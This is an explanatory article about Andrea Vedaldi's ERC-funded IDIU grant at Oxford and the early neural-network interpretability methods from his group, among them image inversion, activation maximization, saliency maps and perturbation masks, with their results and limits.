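# Andrea Vedaldi's ERC grant IDIU and early neural network visualization

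## What was the IDIU grant, and what did it pay for?

Integrated and Detailed Image Understanding (IDIU) was a research grant of about €1.5 million from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funding body for frontier research. Andrea Vedaldi held it from 2015 to 2021 at the University of Oxford, in the Visual Geometry Group, an engineering department laboratory that works on computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. Most of the papers from the grant address ordinary computer vision problems, such as recognising objects, tracking them, or learning their shapes from unlabelled pictures.

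IDIU has a place in the history of interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network has learned and how it reaches its outputs, because of a minority of those papers. By 2015 neural networks had overtaken the older methods of recognising images, but nobody could explain in much detail why they worked so well. Vedaldi and his students built some of the early tools for investigating this. One group of methods rebuilds an image from the numbers inside a network, and another finds the part of an image that a network's decision depends on. Some of this Oxford work, though, came before the grant or had other funders.

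### How a neural network processes an image

To a computer an image is a grid of numbers. A typical image classifier of the mid-2010s took in 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers, and produced 1,000 scores, one for each kind of object in its training data. Between input and output lie the network's layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it and computes new ones, and the small calculators that make up a layer are its units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and (in most networks of this kind) replaces a negative total with zero:

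a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, so no engineer decides that a given unit should respond to, say, fur. Researchers therefore have to find out what a unit does.

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. A filter that responds to a vertical edge in the top left corner therefore responds to the same edge anywhere else, and each filter produces a grid of activations. The next layer applies its own filters to those grids, so later layers can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last few layers usually have no grid, and each of their units is connected to every unit in the previous layer.

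A layer's representation of an image, or its code, is the list of all the layer's activations for that image. In mathematical notation it is Φ(x), where x is the image. The later layers receive only this code, so if two photographs have exactly the same code, every later layer computes the same result for both, however different they look to a person. Finding out which images share a code therefore reveals some of the information the network has discarded.

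During training, the gradient gives, for every weight in the network, the rate at which the network's error would change if that weight rose slightly. Measuring these rates one weight at a time would take millions of runs. Backpropagation computes them all together, using about as much computation as running the network once more. It works back from the output layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to combine each layer's own rate of change with the result so far.

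The same procedure also works with the weights held fixed and the image allowed to vary. The gradient then consists of one number per pixel value, ∂S/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which a score S, such as the score for "fox", would rise if pixel value xᵢ rose a little. These numbers show which pixels the score is sensitive to. A researcher can also change the image slightly in the direction they indicate, compute them again, and repeat until the network responds the way she wants. The best-known Oxford visualization methods use the gradient in one of these two ways.

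Researchers trained most of these networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The version used for an annual competition had about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and people had checked the labels by hand. That labour was expensive, and IDIU came to focus mainly on reducing it.

### The award

An ERC Starting Grant lets a researcher who finished a doctorate two to seven years earlier set up a team at a European institution. According to the European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants* (2014), each grant provided up to €2 million for up to five years.

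IDIU was project 638009, funded under the call ERC-2014-STG. Its financial record is *Integrated and Detailed Image Understanding* in CORDIS, the European Commission's public database of the research it funds. The EU paid the full cost of €1,497,271, and Oxford was the only beneficiary. The award was average in size. According to the European Research Council's *ERC backs additional 47 top researchers in 2014 Starting Grant call* (2015), 375 winners shared almost €550 million, or a little under €1.5 million each. About 11.5% of applicants succeeded. The ERC expected the winners to take on more than 1,600 postdocs and doctoral students, or roughly four per grant.

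Vedaldi was probably a late addition to that group. His name is missing from the UK section of the European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants 2014 Results All domains*, the 15 December 2014 list of the first 328 winners. The ERC received another €64 million in January 2015 and announced 47 more winners on 3 March, twelve of them at UK institutions.

Published sources give different end dates for the grant. Up2Europe's *Integrated and Detailed Image Understanding (IDIU)*, an entry on a search site for European projects, lists the project as running from 1 August 2015 to 31 July 2020 and still marks it as ongoing. Opendata, web and dolomites' *Integrated and Detailed Image Understanding*, which republishes the Commission's open data, has the same start date but an end date of 31 July 2021. The later date must be right, because the team's last report to the Commission covers February 2020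 to 31 July 2021. Starting Grants run for at most five years, so the sixth year was presumably an extension, and Up2Europe presumably still shows the original end date.

### What the team promised and what it reported

According to the CORDIS record, the project had two goals. First, Vedaldi wanted machines to extract far more from an image than the name of the main object. Where existing systems might detect a "person", he wanted a description such as "person wearing a red uniform, tall, brown haired" that also mentioned a bayonet and long black hat. Second, he wanted to do this efficiently, using shared representations for many tasks at once, from detecting edges to recognising thousands of types of object. The systems would extend themselves by learning from internet images with very little human supervision. The team would release the results as open-source software and demonstrate them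 in image search.

The "understanding" in the project's title is the machine's understanding of images. The objective includes nothing about explaining how a network works or about safety.

Six years later, in the final report (CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*), the team described three lines of technical progress. The first was learning with little or no supervision. The team built a system that learned the parts of objects from examples it found through a web search engine, and developed a principle it called factor learning, by which a computer learns the structure of objects from images alone. The second was integration. The team developed single networks that handled very different kinds of image, from handwritten digits to animals, and were ten to a hundred times smaller than a set of separate models. The third was a set of methods, "including theory", for understanding what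 deep learning produces. The team called current models black boxes and wrote that its techniques made it possible to visualize what happens inside a deep network, and so to understand better how it works and what its limits are.

The official report does mention interpretability, but that doesn't show it was central to the project. Elsewhere in the report, the team summed up the project's aims as "detailed, unsupervised and integrated image and video analysis", and their list of the main innovations covers unsupervised learning, datasets and software, but not visualization. The practical uses they reported were also conventional, such as a partnership with the car-parts maker Continental on assisted driving.

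The Commission's article for general readers, CORDIS's *Teaching AI to teach itself*, is about the cost of labelled data and doesn't mention the visualization work. In it, Vedaldi explained that babies learn to understand images largely by themselves, while AI needs "extensive and detailed manual supervision". He singled out a sub-area called internal learning as the project's contribution. Judging by these three texts, interpretability was a sideline that the team thought worth reporting to its funder. Vedaldi hadn't requested the money for it, and the Commission didn't promote it afterwards.

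### Counting the papers

The publication list on CORDIS's *Integrated and Detailed Image Understanding* page has 62 entries, and Vedaldi is an author of every one. Conference and journal versions of the same work count as separate entries, as with *Deep Image Prior* and *HPatches*, a benchmark for matching image patches. Seven of the 62 are about interpretability, counting only entries whose main subject is what a trained network represents or how it arrives at an output.

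| Paper | Authors | Year | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-images* | Mahendran, Vedaldi | 2016 | Rebuilding images from a network's codes |
| *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* | Mahendran, Vedaldi | 2016 | Methods that trace an activation back to the image |
| *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* | Fong, Vedaldi | 2017 | Finding the region whose removal changes a decision |
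| *Net2Vec* | Fong, Vedaldi | 2018 | How groups of filters encode a concept |
| *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* | Lenc, Vedaldi | 2018 | How codes change when the image changes, and whether two networks' codes are interchangeable |
| *There and Back Again* | Rebuffi, Fong, Ji, Vedaldi | 2020 | Comparing saliency methods that use backpropagation |
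| *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* | Laina, Fong, Vedaldi | 2020 | Whether people can grasp and describe the concepts a network forms |

The seven papers make up about one in nine of the 62 entries. Two more entries are borderline: *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, from 2019, and *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, from 2020, on how much a network can learn from a single image. Counting both would raise the share to about one in seven. Either way, this work was a small part of the output, but it continued from near the start of the grant to near its end. It also depended on a few people. Ruth Fong, then a doctoral student in the group, is an author of four of the seven papers.

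The rest of the list includes work on tracking objects, discovering landmarks on faces and bodies, 3D reconstruction, and using networks to predict how stacks of objects will fall. A few of these are somewhat relevant to interpretability without being about it. *Deep Image Prior*, for instance, is about restoring damaged images, but its findings bear on what the structure of a convolutional network contributes before any training.

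The public record gives one total for the whole project and no breakdown by topic. The share of papers on a topic is a poor guide to spending, because papers differ enormously in cost and other funders paid for some of the people who wrote them. Multiplying €1.5 million by 7/62, which gives about €170,000, would therefore mean very little.

### Who paid for which paper

The 2016 article on natural pre-images, for example, had shared funding: IDIU supported Vedaldi's work on it, and the oil company BP supported his co-author, the doctoral student Aravindh Mahendran. The CORDIS list shows which papers the team reported as outputs of the project, but the ERC didn't necessarily pay for all the work behind them.

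The article also extends work that IDIU cannot have paid for. Mahendran and Vedaldi released their first paper on rebuilding images from network codes in November 2014, nine months before the grant began and a few weeks before the ERC announced any winners from the call. Karel Lenc and Vedaldi released a first version of their equivariance study that same month. The grant helped pay for the longer journal versions of both studies.

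In an even earlier paper, from 2013, Karen Simonyan, Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman used gradients to make saliency maps, pictures that score each pixel by its importance to a network's output. They credited a different ERC grant, VisRec (number 228180), which Zisserman held, though the paper is among Vedaldi's best-known interpretability work and could easily be mistaken for a product of IDIU. VisRec came from the ERC's 2008 call for Advanced Grants, the scheme for established researchers, and its objective on CORDIS was a "visual google" that could search pictures and video for objects, actions and materials. The ERC gave both grants to Oxford researchers to improve image recognition, not to explain networks, but each also supported some interpretability research.

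In 2019, Fong, Mandela Patrick and Vedaldi published extremal perturbations, a successor to the meaningful perturbation method. They did the work at Facebook AI Research, and the CORDIS list doesn't include the paper, even though IDIU still had two years left. The paper belongs to the same line of research as the grant's papers, but this evidence suggests it isn't one of them.

### The follow-on grant

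Vedaldi won a second ERC award in December 2020, a Consolidator Grant, which is for researchers seven to twelve years past the doctorate. It was one of eight that Oxford received at the time, each worth about €2 million according to the University of Oxford (2020). The project is called UNION, short for Unsupervised Perception. Vedaldi's page on the website of VLFeat, one of his software libraries, lists its start date as May 2022.

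UNION continues the part of IDIU that aimed to learn without labels. CORDIS's *Machine learning without manual supervision* uses the word "interpretable" in stating the project's objective. One of the two hypotheses is that a machine can learn concepts such as objects, their 3D shape and their physics without supervision, in a form that still makes sense to a person. This hypothesis concerns what a machine can learn and does not set out a plan to inspect networks. The team has kept some of its earlier interest in how networks work, though. In CORDIS's *Unsupervised Perception*, a report on the period to May 2025, the team described studying how text-to-image generators operate. It had also found that standard vision-language models learn what circling something in a picture means from very little relevant data, and that the same sensitivity can lead them to pick up undesirable biases.

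## How can an image be rebuilt from a network's internal code?

Most layers discard information, so no formula turns a code back into the exact image that produced it. Researchers can instead start with any image, compare its code with the target code, and keep adjusting the pixels until the two codes match. They call the result a pre-image of the code and the procedure inversion.

The idea dates from the 1980s. R. J. Williams described it in 1986, and in *Inversion of multilayer nets* (1989), Linden and Kindermann developed a version for networks with many layers. They noted that the answer isn't unique and depends on where the search starts.

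If an image has two pixels with values (8, 2) and its code is their sum, 10, then the pairs (3, 7) and (10, 0) have the same code. A search for the image might start from random values such as (1, 3). Their sum is 6 too low and both pixels affect it equally, so the gradient raises each of them by 3, and the search ends at (4, 6). The code matches perfectly, but the difference between the two pixels comes entirely from the random start. In a full-sized image, such leftover differences look like noise.

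One remedy is to prefer smooth images. If the search also penalizes the squared difference between neighbouring pixels, the penalty is 36 for (8, 2), 4 for (4, 6) and 0 for (5, 5), so the search returns (5, 5). This pair matches the code exactly but isn't the original image, because the code fixes only the sum of the two pixels and the penalty determines how that sum is split between them.

A natural image prior is a penalty that favours images resembling photographs over noise. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) added such priors to inversion and applied the method to a large modern network.

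### The method

Mahendran and Vedaldi looked for the image x that makes this total as small as possible:

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁R₁(x) + λ₂R₂(x)

Φ₀ is the target code and Φ(x) is the code of the current image. The first term adds up the squared differences between the two codes and divides by the squared size of the target, so it is zero for a perfect match and comparable from layer to layer. (They also multiplied x by a constant to put it in the network's usual brightness range, which the formula leaves out.)

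R₁ discourages extreme pixel values. It is the sum of the mean-subtracted pixel values, each raised to the sixth power, so values near the mean add little to the penalty and extreme ones add a great deal.

R₂ discourages abrupt changes between neighbours. For each pixel it takes the difference from the pixel to the right and from the pixel below, and combines them:

R₂(x) = Σ [(x_right − x)² + (x_below − x)²]^(β/2)

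The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. The search then runs as follows:

1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run the network up to the chosen layer to get Φ(x).
3. Compute the total above.
4. Use backpropagation to get the gradient of the total for every pixel value.
5. Move every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the total, and go back to step 2.

Each step also carries over part of the previous ones, a standard technique called momentum that speeds up the search. In a later version of the method, about 300 steps were enough. On an ordinary processor, this took from a few seconds for early layers to a few minutes for deep ones.

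When the exponent β is 1, R₂ is the total variation of the image, a common penalty in image processing. If brightness rises from 0 to 10 across a row of pixels, a single jump of 10 and five steps of 2 both give a penalty of 10, so the penalty does not discourage the jump. In two dimensions, the penalty is often lowest when the whole change is concentrated along a short boundary around one point. AlexNet-style networks also skip over many positions as they process an image, and with β = 1 the reconstructions had bright spikes at the positions the network had sampled.

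Mahendran and Vedaldi raised β to 2. The jump then costs 100 and the gradual rise only 20, so the spikes disappear. Real photographs contain sharp edges, however, and the new penalty blurs those too. (With β = 2 the formula is no longer total variation, as the two conceded in a footnote in 2016, but other researchers went on calling it the TV prior.)

### What the first experiments found

Mahendran and Vedaldi first tested their method on HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), a hand-designed image descriptor that records the strength and direction of edges in each small cell of a picture. They used 100 images from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers hold back from training. They measured error as the distance between the reconstruction's code and the target code, as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of two different test images. Their error was 28%, compared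 with 66% for HOGgles, an earlier method trained to turn HOG codes into pictures. HOGgles took two or three seconds per image, while their method took a minute.

The size of that lead depends on the measure. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search directly minimizes the distance between codes, so measuring code distance favors it. When Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) compared the reconstructed images with the originals in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, the two methods did about equally well, with errors of 0.63 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's and 0.61 for HOGgles. The 28% therefore doesn't show that Mahendran and Vedaldi's method recovers the original photograph better. Code distance is still a reasonable measure for their purpose, which was to find different images that a network treats as the same.

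The main experiment used a close copy of AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the codes of 100 images from each of its 20 layers, counting every processing step as a layer. They were surprised to find the network about as easy to invert as HOG. With their preferred settings, the average error exceeded 20% at only four layers, and the highest was 25.7%. The last layer, whose code has only 1,000 numbers, had the lowest error, at 8.5%.

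Yet the pictures from that layer looked the least like the originals. Codes from the convolutional layers gave nearly photographic images that grew fuzzier with depth. Codes from the fully connected layers near the end gave images with parts similar to those in the photograph, but rearranged. From the last layers, a picture of a flamingo was rebuilt as several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. The network gave all of these images nearly the same code as the original. Dosovitskiy and Brox found evidence that the last layers record where things are in a picture as well as what they are, although these images might suggest otherwise.

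### Images that excite a chosen unit

Inversion needs the code of a real image as its target. A researcher can also search without a target code, for the image x that maximizes a particular unit's activation h(x). Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) called this activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They kept the overall magnitude of the pixel values, ‖x‖, fixed, because otherwise the search could often raise the activation just by making the pixels more extreme.

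Their images were tiny, with handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels and patches of photographs measuring 12 by 12. They tried nine random starts for each unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the technique to a network trained on ImageNet. Each unit in its last layer scores one known category, so they could ask for a picture of that category by maximizing

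S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the score for category c on image I, and the second term penalizes large pixel values. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result.

They used the raw score rather than the probability that the network computes from all 1,000 scores. The probability of "goose" can rise because the scores for everything else fall, without the image becoming any more like a goose. When they tried maximizing the probability, the pictures were less striking. The pictures they got from the raw score showed several aspects of a category at once. (The paper's other technique, the saliency map, applies the same gradient to a real photograph.)

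This penalty limits brightness but ignores whether neighbouring pixels are similar. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, brought the smoothness penalty to activation maximization and put three kinds of picture into one framework. Only the first term of the objective differs:

| Use | What the search does | Starting image |
|---|---|---|
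| Inversion | Matches the code of a given photograph | Noise |
| Activation maximization | Raises the activation of one chosen unit | Noise |
| Caricaturization | Raises all the activations that a given photograph already produces, in proportion to their strength | The photograph |

They also adopted a trick from Google's DeepDream work, shifting the image by a few random pixels in each round, which gave crisper results.

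A caricature exaggerates whatever a layer already detects. When Mahendran and Vedaldi caricatured a photograph of a red fox, the first layers only strengthened the colours. A middle layer brought out round shapes, and the last convolutional layer brought out the fox's head. The fully connected layers added extra fox heads to the background.

The results for single units were harder to interpret. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed the first few filters of each convolutional layer instead of picking out the ones that looked meaningful, which would have made the units seem much easier to understand. The patterns became more complex with depth, and some resembled objects or parts of objects, but most had no obvious meaning. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggested that a network spreads its information over many units, so a person would have to look at combinations of them.

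### Two checks on the reconstructions

An error of 10 or 20% is hard to interpret by itself, so in 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi also fed the reconstructions back to the network. With a suitable amount of smoothing for each layer, the network gave more than 80% of the reconstructions the same category as the original photograph in most cases, so the remaining errors were usually too small to change the category. Passing this check is only weak evidence that a reconstruction is faithful, because any image with a close enough code would pass, including one that looks like static.

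The other check was a small study with 13 people, all new to this line of research or to computer vision. Each saw pairs of reconstructions from the same code, made with no smoothing, a little or a lot, and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. They preferred at least some smoothing for all four layers tested, and a lot for the very deep ones. This supports the claim that the prior makes the pictures easier to read, but the study didn't test whether the easier picture is a more accurate guide to the code.

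### Other ways to fill the gap

Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the search with a second network, trained on ImageNet to predict a photograph from its code. They trained a separate network for each AlexNet layer. Training minimized the average squared pixel error, and the prediction that minimizes this error is the average of all the natural images that could have produced the code. In the two-pixel example, if the left pixel in real photographs were usually 4 brighter than the right one, the network would output (7, 3) for a code of 10.

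This takes about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. The averages are blurry, and the network fills gaps with what it has learned. For example, given HOG codes from black-and-white pictures, it usually coloured grass and sky correctly.

Dosovitskiy and Brox's main finding was that an image's colours and the rough position of its objects can be recovered even from AlexNet's last layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures, including the scrambled flamingos, had lost both. Guesswork can't easily explain the recovered colours, because when Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple to green or blue, they could still recover the colour accurately from the last layer, and few training photographs can have shown blue apples. Most of this information was in the small scores for categories other than the network's top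 prediction. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search probably missed it because small mismatches in those scores barely affect the total error. So if a detail is missing from a reconstruction, that is only weak evidence that it is missing from the code.

A trained network has the drawback that its pictures partly reflect its training photographs. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2018), in *Deep Image Prior*, an output of IDIU, avoided this by using a network with no training at all. The network, f, turns a fixed block of random numbers z into an image, and its own weights θ also start out random. Instead of adjusting pixels, the search adjusts about two million of these weights:

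minimize ‖Φ(f_θ(z)) − Φ₀‖² over θ

The prior comes from the convolutional network itself, which produces some images much more readily than others, so there is no separate penalty. To show this, Ulyanov and colleagues made the network reproduce a photograph, the photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. It fitted the first two far sooner than the last two. They linked this to the network's shared filters, which tend to make different patches of the output resemble each other, as patches of a photograph do.

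With enough steps, the network can also reproduce noise, so the researcher has to stop before it does. In one test on a heavily compressed picture, the output was free of blocky compression marks after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 steps the network had reproduced them.

The untrained network scored 27.0 on a common measure of quality (higher is better) when it enlarged pictures from a standard test set fourfold. Ordinary interpolation scored 26.1, and a network trained for the task scored 28.5. Many researchers took up the idea, and *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) describes untrained networks as a highly successful alternative to methods that learn from data.

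Judging by eye, Ulyanov and colleagues reported that the new prior gave much clearer inversions than the smoothness penalty, especially from AlexNet's fully connected layers. A longer version of the paper, Ulyanov (2017, dated by its first draft), extends the comparison to activation maximization. In that comparison, the new prior gave more natural pictures for AlexNet, but the benefit was less clear for VGG-16, a deeper network.

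### Does the prior make the picture?

All these methods combine a code with a prior, an assumption about what images should look like. A critic can therefore object that countless images match the code, nearly all of them meaningless, and that the prior merely selects one that looks natural.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's own results partly support this. In 2014 they tried a much weaker smoothness penalty. The codes still matched very accurately, but the images had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". For AlexNet's last layer, the weakest of the three penalty settings they measured gave an error of 5.3%, against 8.5% for the one they preferred. They accepted the worse match because they wanted pictures that people could understand. The comparison in *Deep Image Prior* is also consistent with this, since smoothing, a trained network and an untrained one gave visibly different pictures from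 the same AlexNet codes.

They argued in defence that these networks learn only from photographs and people use them on photographs, so their response to static matters comparatively little. They also argued that the smoothness penalty is too simple to account for what the pictures show, because it contains no information about objects such as foxes. The penalty also suppresses fine detail equally in every colour, so they reasoned that the large green areas in some reconstructions from deep layers probably came from the network.

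Smoothing can't invent a fox's eye, but the network's weights could supply one that isn't in the photograph's code. The search passes through these weights, which store what the network learned about foxes in general. Activation maximization produces recognizable pieces of animals with no photograph to copy. An eye in a reconstruction from a deep layer could therefore belong to the original fox or be a generic one that raises the right activations. A single reconstruction isn't enough to tell which, but comparing many reconstructions with their originals helps.

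A stronger prior makes it harder to judge what an image shows about the network. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* used a trained image generator as the prior for activation maximization and produced pictures that "look almost real". Much of that realism presumably comes from the generator, regardless of what the unit responds to.

Setting unnatural images aside is harder to defend. By 2014 researchers already knew that noise too faint for a person to notice could change a network's answer, and someone can add such noise deliberately to fool a network. Mahendran and Vedaldi acknowledged that networks confuse natural images with unnatural ones. Their prior excludes the unnatural ones, so the pictures show how a network represents ordinary photographs but reveal little about how it can fail.

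Even a perfect reconstruction would show only what information a layer holds. Later layers may not use much of it. For example, a network can store the colour of the grass behind a fox without using it to classify the animal as a fox.

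## How can one find the parts of an image behind a network's decision?

Attribution means finding which parts of an input are responsible for a network's output, such as the score for "fox". The Oxford group first used the gradient to do this, and later blurred parts of the image and measured how the output changed.

### The gradient as a saliency map

The saliency map that Simonyan and colleagues introduced in 2013 takes a single backward pass. Each pixel's entry in the map is the largest absolute gradient of the category's score, S_c, among the pixel's three colours:

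M = max over colours of |∂S_c/∂x|

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the highest values to lie on the object.

They tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, where a program makes five guesses per photograph, each with a category and a box around the object. They sampled the object's colours from the top 5% of pixels in the map and the background's from the bottom 30%. They then found the object's outline with a standard segmentation algorithm and drew a box around it. All five guesses were wrong for 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but the winner had trained on the locations of objects, while their network had learned only from category names. The group's 2012 entry had used location labels and still done worse, at 50.0%, though it relied on older hand-designed features, so some of the improvement probably came from the better classifier.

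Simonyan and colleagues justified the gradient using a linear model, in which a pixel's weight seems a natural measure of its importance. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used the same model to argue against the gradient. The gradient of a linear score is the list of weights, so the map is identical for every image.

If the score is 3x₁ + x₂, a two-pixel image with values (0, 5) scores 5. The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks the first pixel higher. But setting the first pixel to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero, while setting the second to zero reduces the score to zero. Multiplying each gradient component by its pixel value gives (0, 5), which matches how much the score drops when each pixel is set to zero.

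That fix assumes that zero means "nothing there". If deleting a pixel meant replacing it with 5, deleting the first would raise the score by 15 and deleting the second would have no effect. So a researcher has to choose what to compare the image with, and that choice can reverse the answer. The gradient correctly measures the effect of small changes, but people often read it as the effect of removing something. Fong and Vedaldi thought a milder form of this problem could explain why neural networks' gradient maps are so diffuse, with strong responses in apparently irrelevant places.

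### Sharper pictures from altered backward passes

Other researchers had made the maps look better by altering the backward pass. DeConvNet, a method that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used to show which patterns excite a unit, and guided backpropagation both differ from ordinary backpropagation mainly in how they go back through the units that replace negative totals with zero. Suppose three such units had totals of 4, 1 and −2 on the way forward, and signals of 2, −3 and 1 reach them on the way back:

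| Method | Which signals continue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | Those at units whose forward total was positive | 2, −3, 0 |
| DeConvNet | Those that are themselves positive | 2, 0, 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | Those that meet both conditions | 2, 0, 0 |

In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, grouped these methods into one family and compared them. Applying both conditions gave the crispest pictures, with clear edges and little background. Mahendran and Vedaldi then checked whether each picture depended on the unit it was supposed to explain.

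They ran a photograph through AlexNet once and kept two records from the forward pass. One listed the units with positive totals. The other listed where the max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, had found each activation they kept. With these records fixed, they started the backward pass from the most active unit, then a different unit chosen at random, then a random mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, particularly for deep layers. Most of what appeared in the pictures came from the forward records, so the pictures were poor evidence about any individual unit. Activation maximization avoids this problem because it starts from noise and updates the records as the image changes.

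The maps could still find objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them to segment 4,276 ImageNet photographs and measured overlap with the true outline (the shared area divided by the combined area). AlexNet's ordinary gradient maps scored 57.1%, almost matching the 57.3% of a specialized method that had used many more labels. A fixed central blob scored 46.3%, and DeConvNet only 48.3%. A gradient map can therefore pick out the main object without showing why the network chose one category over another, so good localization is weak evidence of a good explanation.

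### Blurring the image to see what matters

Fong and Vedaldi wanted an explanation that anyone could check by editing the image. Their method looks for a perturbation mask, m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (fully blurred) and 1 (untouched). In the "deletion game", it looks for the smallest region that makes the category's probability fall sharply when blurred. In the "preservation game", it looks for the smallest region that keeps the probability high when everything else is blurred. The two games can select different regions. If a photograph shows two foxes, keeping one may be enough to preserve the answer "fox", but deleting the evidence means blurring both.

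The basic deletion game minimizes

λ₁ Σ(1 − m) + p_c(x_m)

where x_m is the image after blurring and p_c is the network's probability for category c. The first term measures how much of the image the mask removes. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the total for each value in the mask, and the search adjusts the mask over about 300 steps. It therefore uses many gradients, each taken after a further edit, where the 2013 map uses one.

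Fong and Vedaldi tried three ways of deleting a region: a constant colour, random noise and blur. They wanted changes that could plausibly happen to a photograph, and they found that constant colours and noise created sharp contrasts that confused the network more easily than blur did. They therefore mostly used blur, strong enough to remove detail over a distance of about ten pixels.

Even so, an unrestricted mask can lower the probability by creating artifacts that affect the network, instead of by removing evidence. In one early attempt, the search produced elaborate swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, which used a constant colour, it left a pole visible and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Both masks changed the network's answer without showing what it normally relies on.

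Fong and Vedaldi made two changes to prevent this. They shifted the image by a few random pixels at each step, so that a pattern that worked only in one exact position would stop working. They also made the mask smooth, by computing it on a grid of 28 by 28 values, enlarging and blurring it, and penalizing differences between neighbours much as the natural image prior does for pixels. The full objective is

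λ₁ Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ Σ‖∇m‖^β + average over shifts of p_c(x_m)

where ∇m is the difference between neighbouring mask values. The restrictions have a cost, since a smooth mask can't isolate very small or intricate evidence.

In the best-known example, a photograph that the network labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each object by hand and confirmed that blurring the spoon lowered the label's probability more than blurring the jar. They suggested that ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars, and the pictures they checked seemed to support this. The hand-blurring is direct evidence of how the network treated this photograph, but their explanation of how it learned the association is more tentative.

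In another photograph, a rival method highlighted a truck's back bumper. Blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, but blurring a box based on the mask sharply reduced it.

### Where the masks did well and badly

To compare methods across many images, Fong and Vedaldi drew a box around the most important area in each map and blurred it. On average, their masks gave the smallest boxes for reducing the probability by 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. This test suits their method, because they made the masks by searching for small regions that lower the same network's probability when blurred. In a second experiment, they applied simplified masks to 5,000 images, and the probabilities also fell quickly when they replaced the region with noise or a constant colour, which partly answers that concern.

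The method did less well in the pointing game, which measures how often the highest point of a map falls on an object of the named category. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with many labelled objects, it scored 37.5%. The leading method, contrastive excitation backprop, scored 51.0%. It traces a category's score backwards through the network and cancels evidence that doesn't distinguish the category from others. The plain gradient scored 36.4%, and always pointing at the centre of the image scored 27.9%.

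Fong and Vedaldi hadn't expected their method to win, since a mask that correctly identified the spoon would count as a miss for chocolate sauce. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), Arras, Osman and Samek made a similar objection to such tests in general, noting that networks can recognise things from their surroundings, such as "sheep" from a green hillside with no sheep on it. But this can't be the whole reason for the low score, because Fong and Vedaldi scored 45.4% when they simply moved a blurred circle around the image and recorded where it lowered the probability most. Blur was evidently a reasonable choice, and the weakness lay in the search for the mask. They had also noticed that the search did poorly on very small objects, which they attributed to the penalties.

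### Fixing the size of the region

Those penalties are also hard to balance because a probability, an area and a measure of smoothness have no common unit. Changing λ₁ or λ₂ gives a different mask, with no obvious way to tell which is right. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fixed the area in advance. They looked for the highest-scoring mask that keeps a given share of the image, such as 10%, and repeated this for several areas. The extremal perturbation is the smallest of these masks that reaches a chosen score, usually the network's score for the whole image.

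To enforce the area, they sorted the mask's values and compared them with a target list containing the right number of zeros and ones. For a four-pixel mask that should keep half the image, the values (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) become (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9) and the target is (0, 0, 1, 1). The squared differences add up to 0.22, and the search reduces this sum towards zero. The formula still has a λ, but it serves to enforce the area, so they set it as high as the computation would allow. Their method of generating masks made them smooth, so they no longer needed a smoothness penalty.

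In principle, no smaller mask can reach the same score. But the researchers tried only six mask areas, between 5% and 80% of the image, and a gradient search can miss the best mask, so the result is a good estimate of the smallest mask.

The new masks were more stable than the old ones and did much better in the pointing game, here with PASCAL VOC, another set of labelled photographs, as well as COCO:

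| Photographs and network | Extremal perturbations | Best rival | Pointing at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, VGG-16 | 88.0% | 86.9% | 69.6% |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | 88.9% | 90.7% | 69.6% |
| COCO, VGG-16 | 51.5% | 54.2% | 27.8% |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 27.8% |

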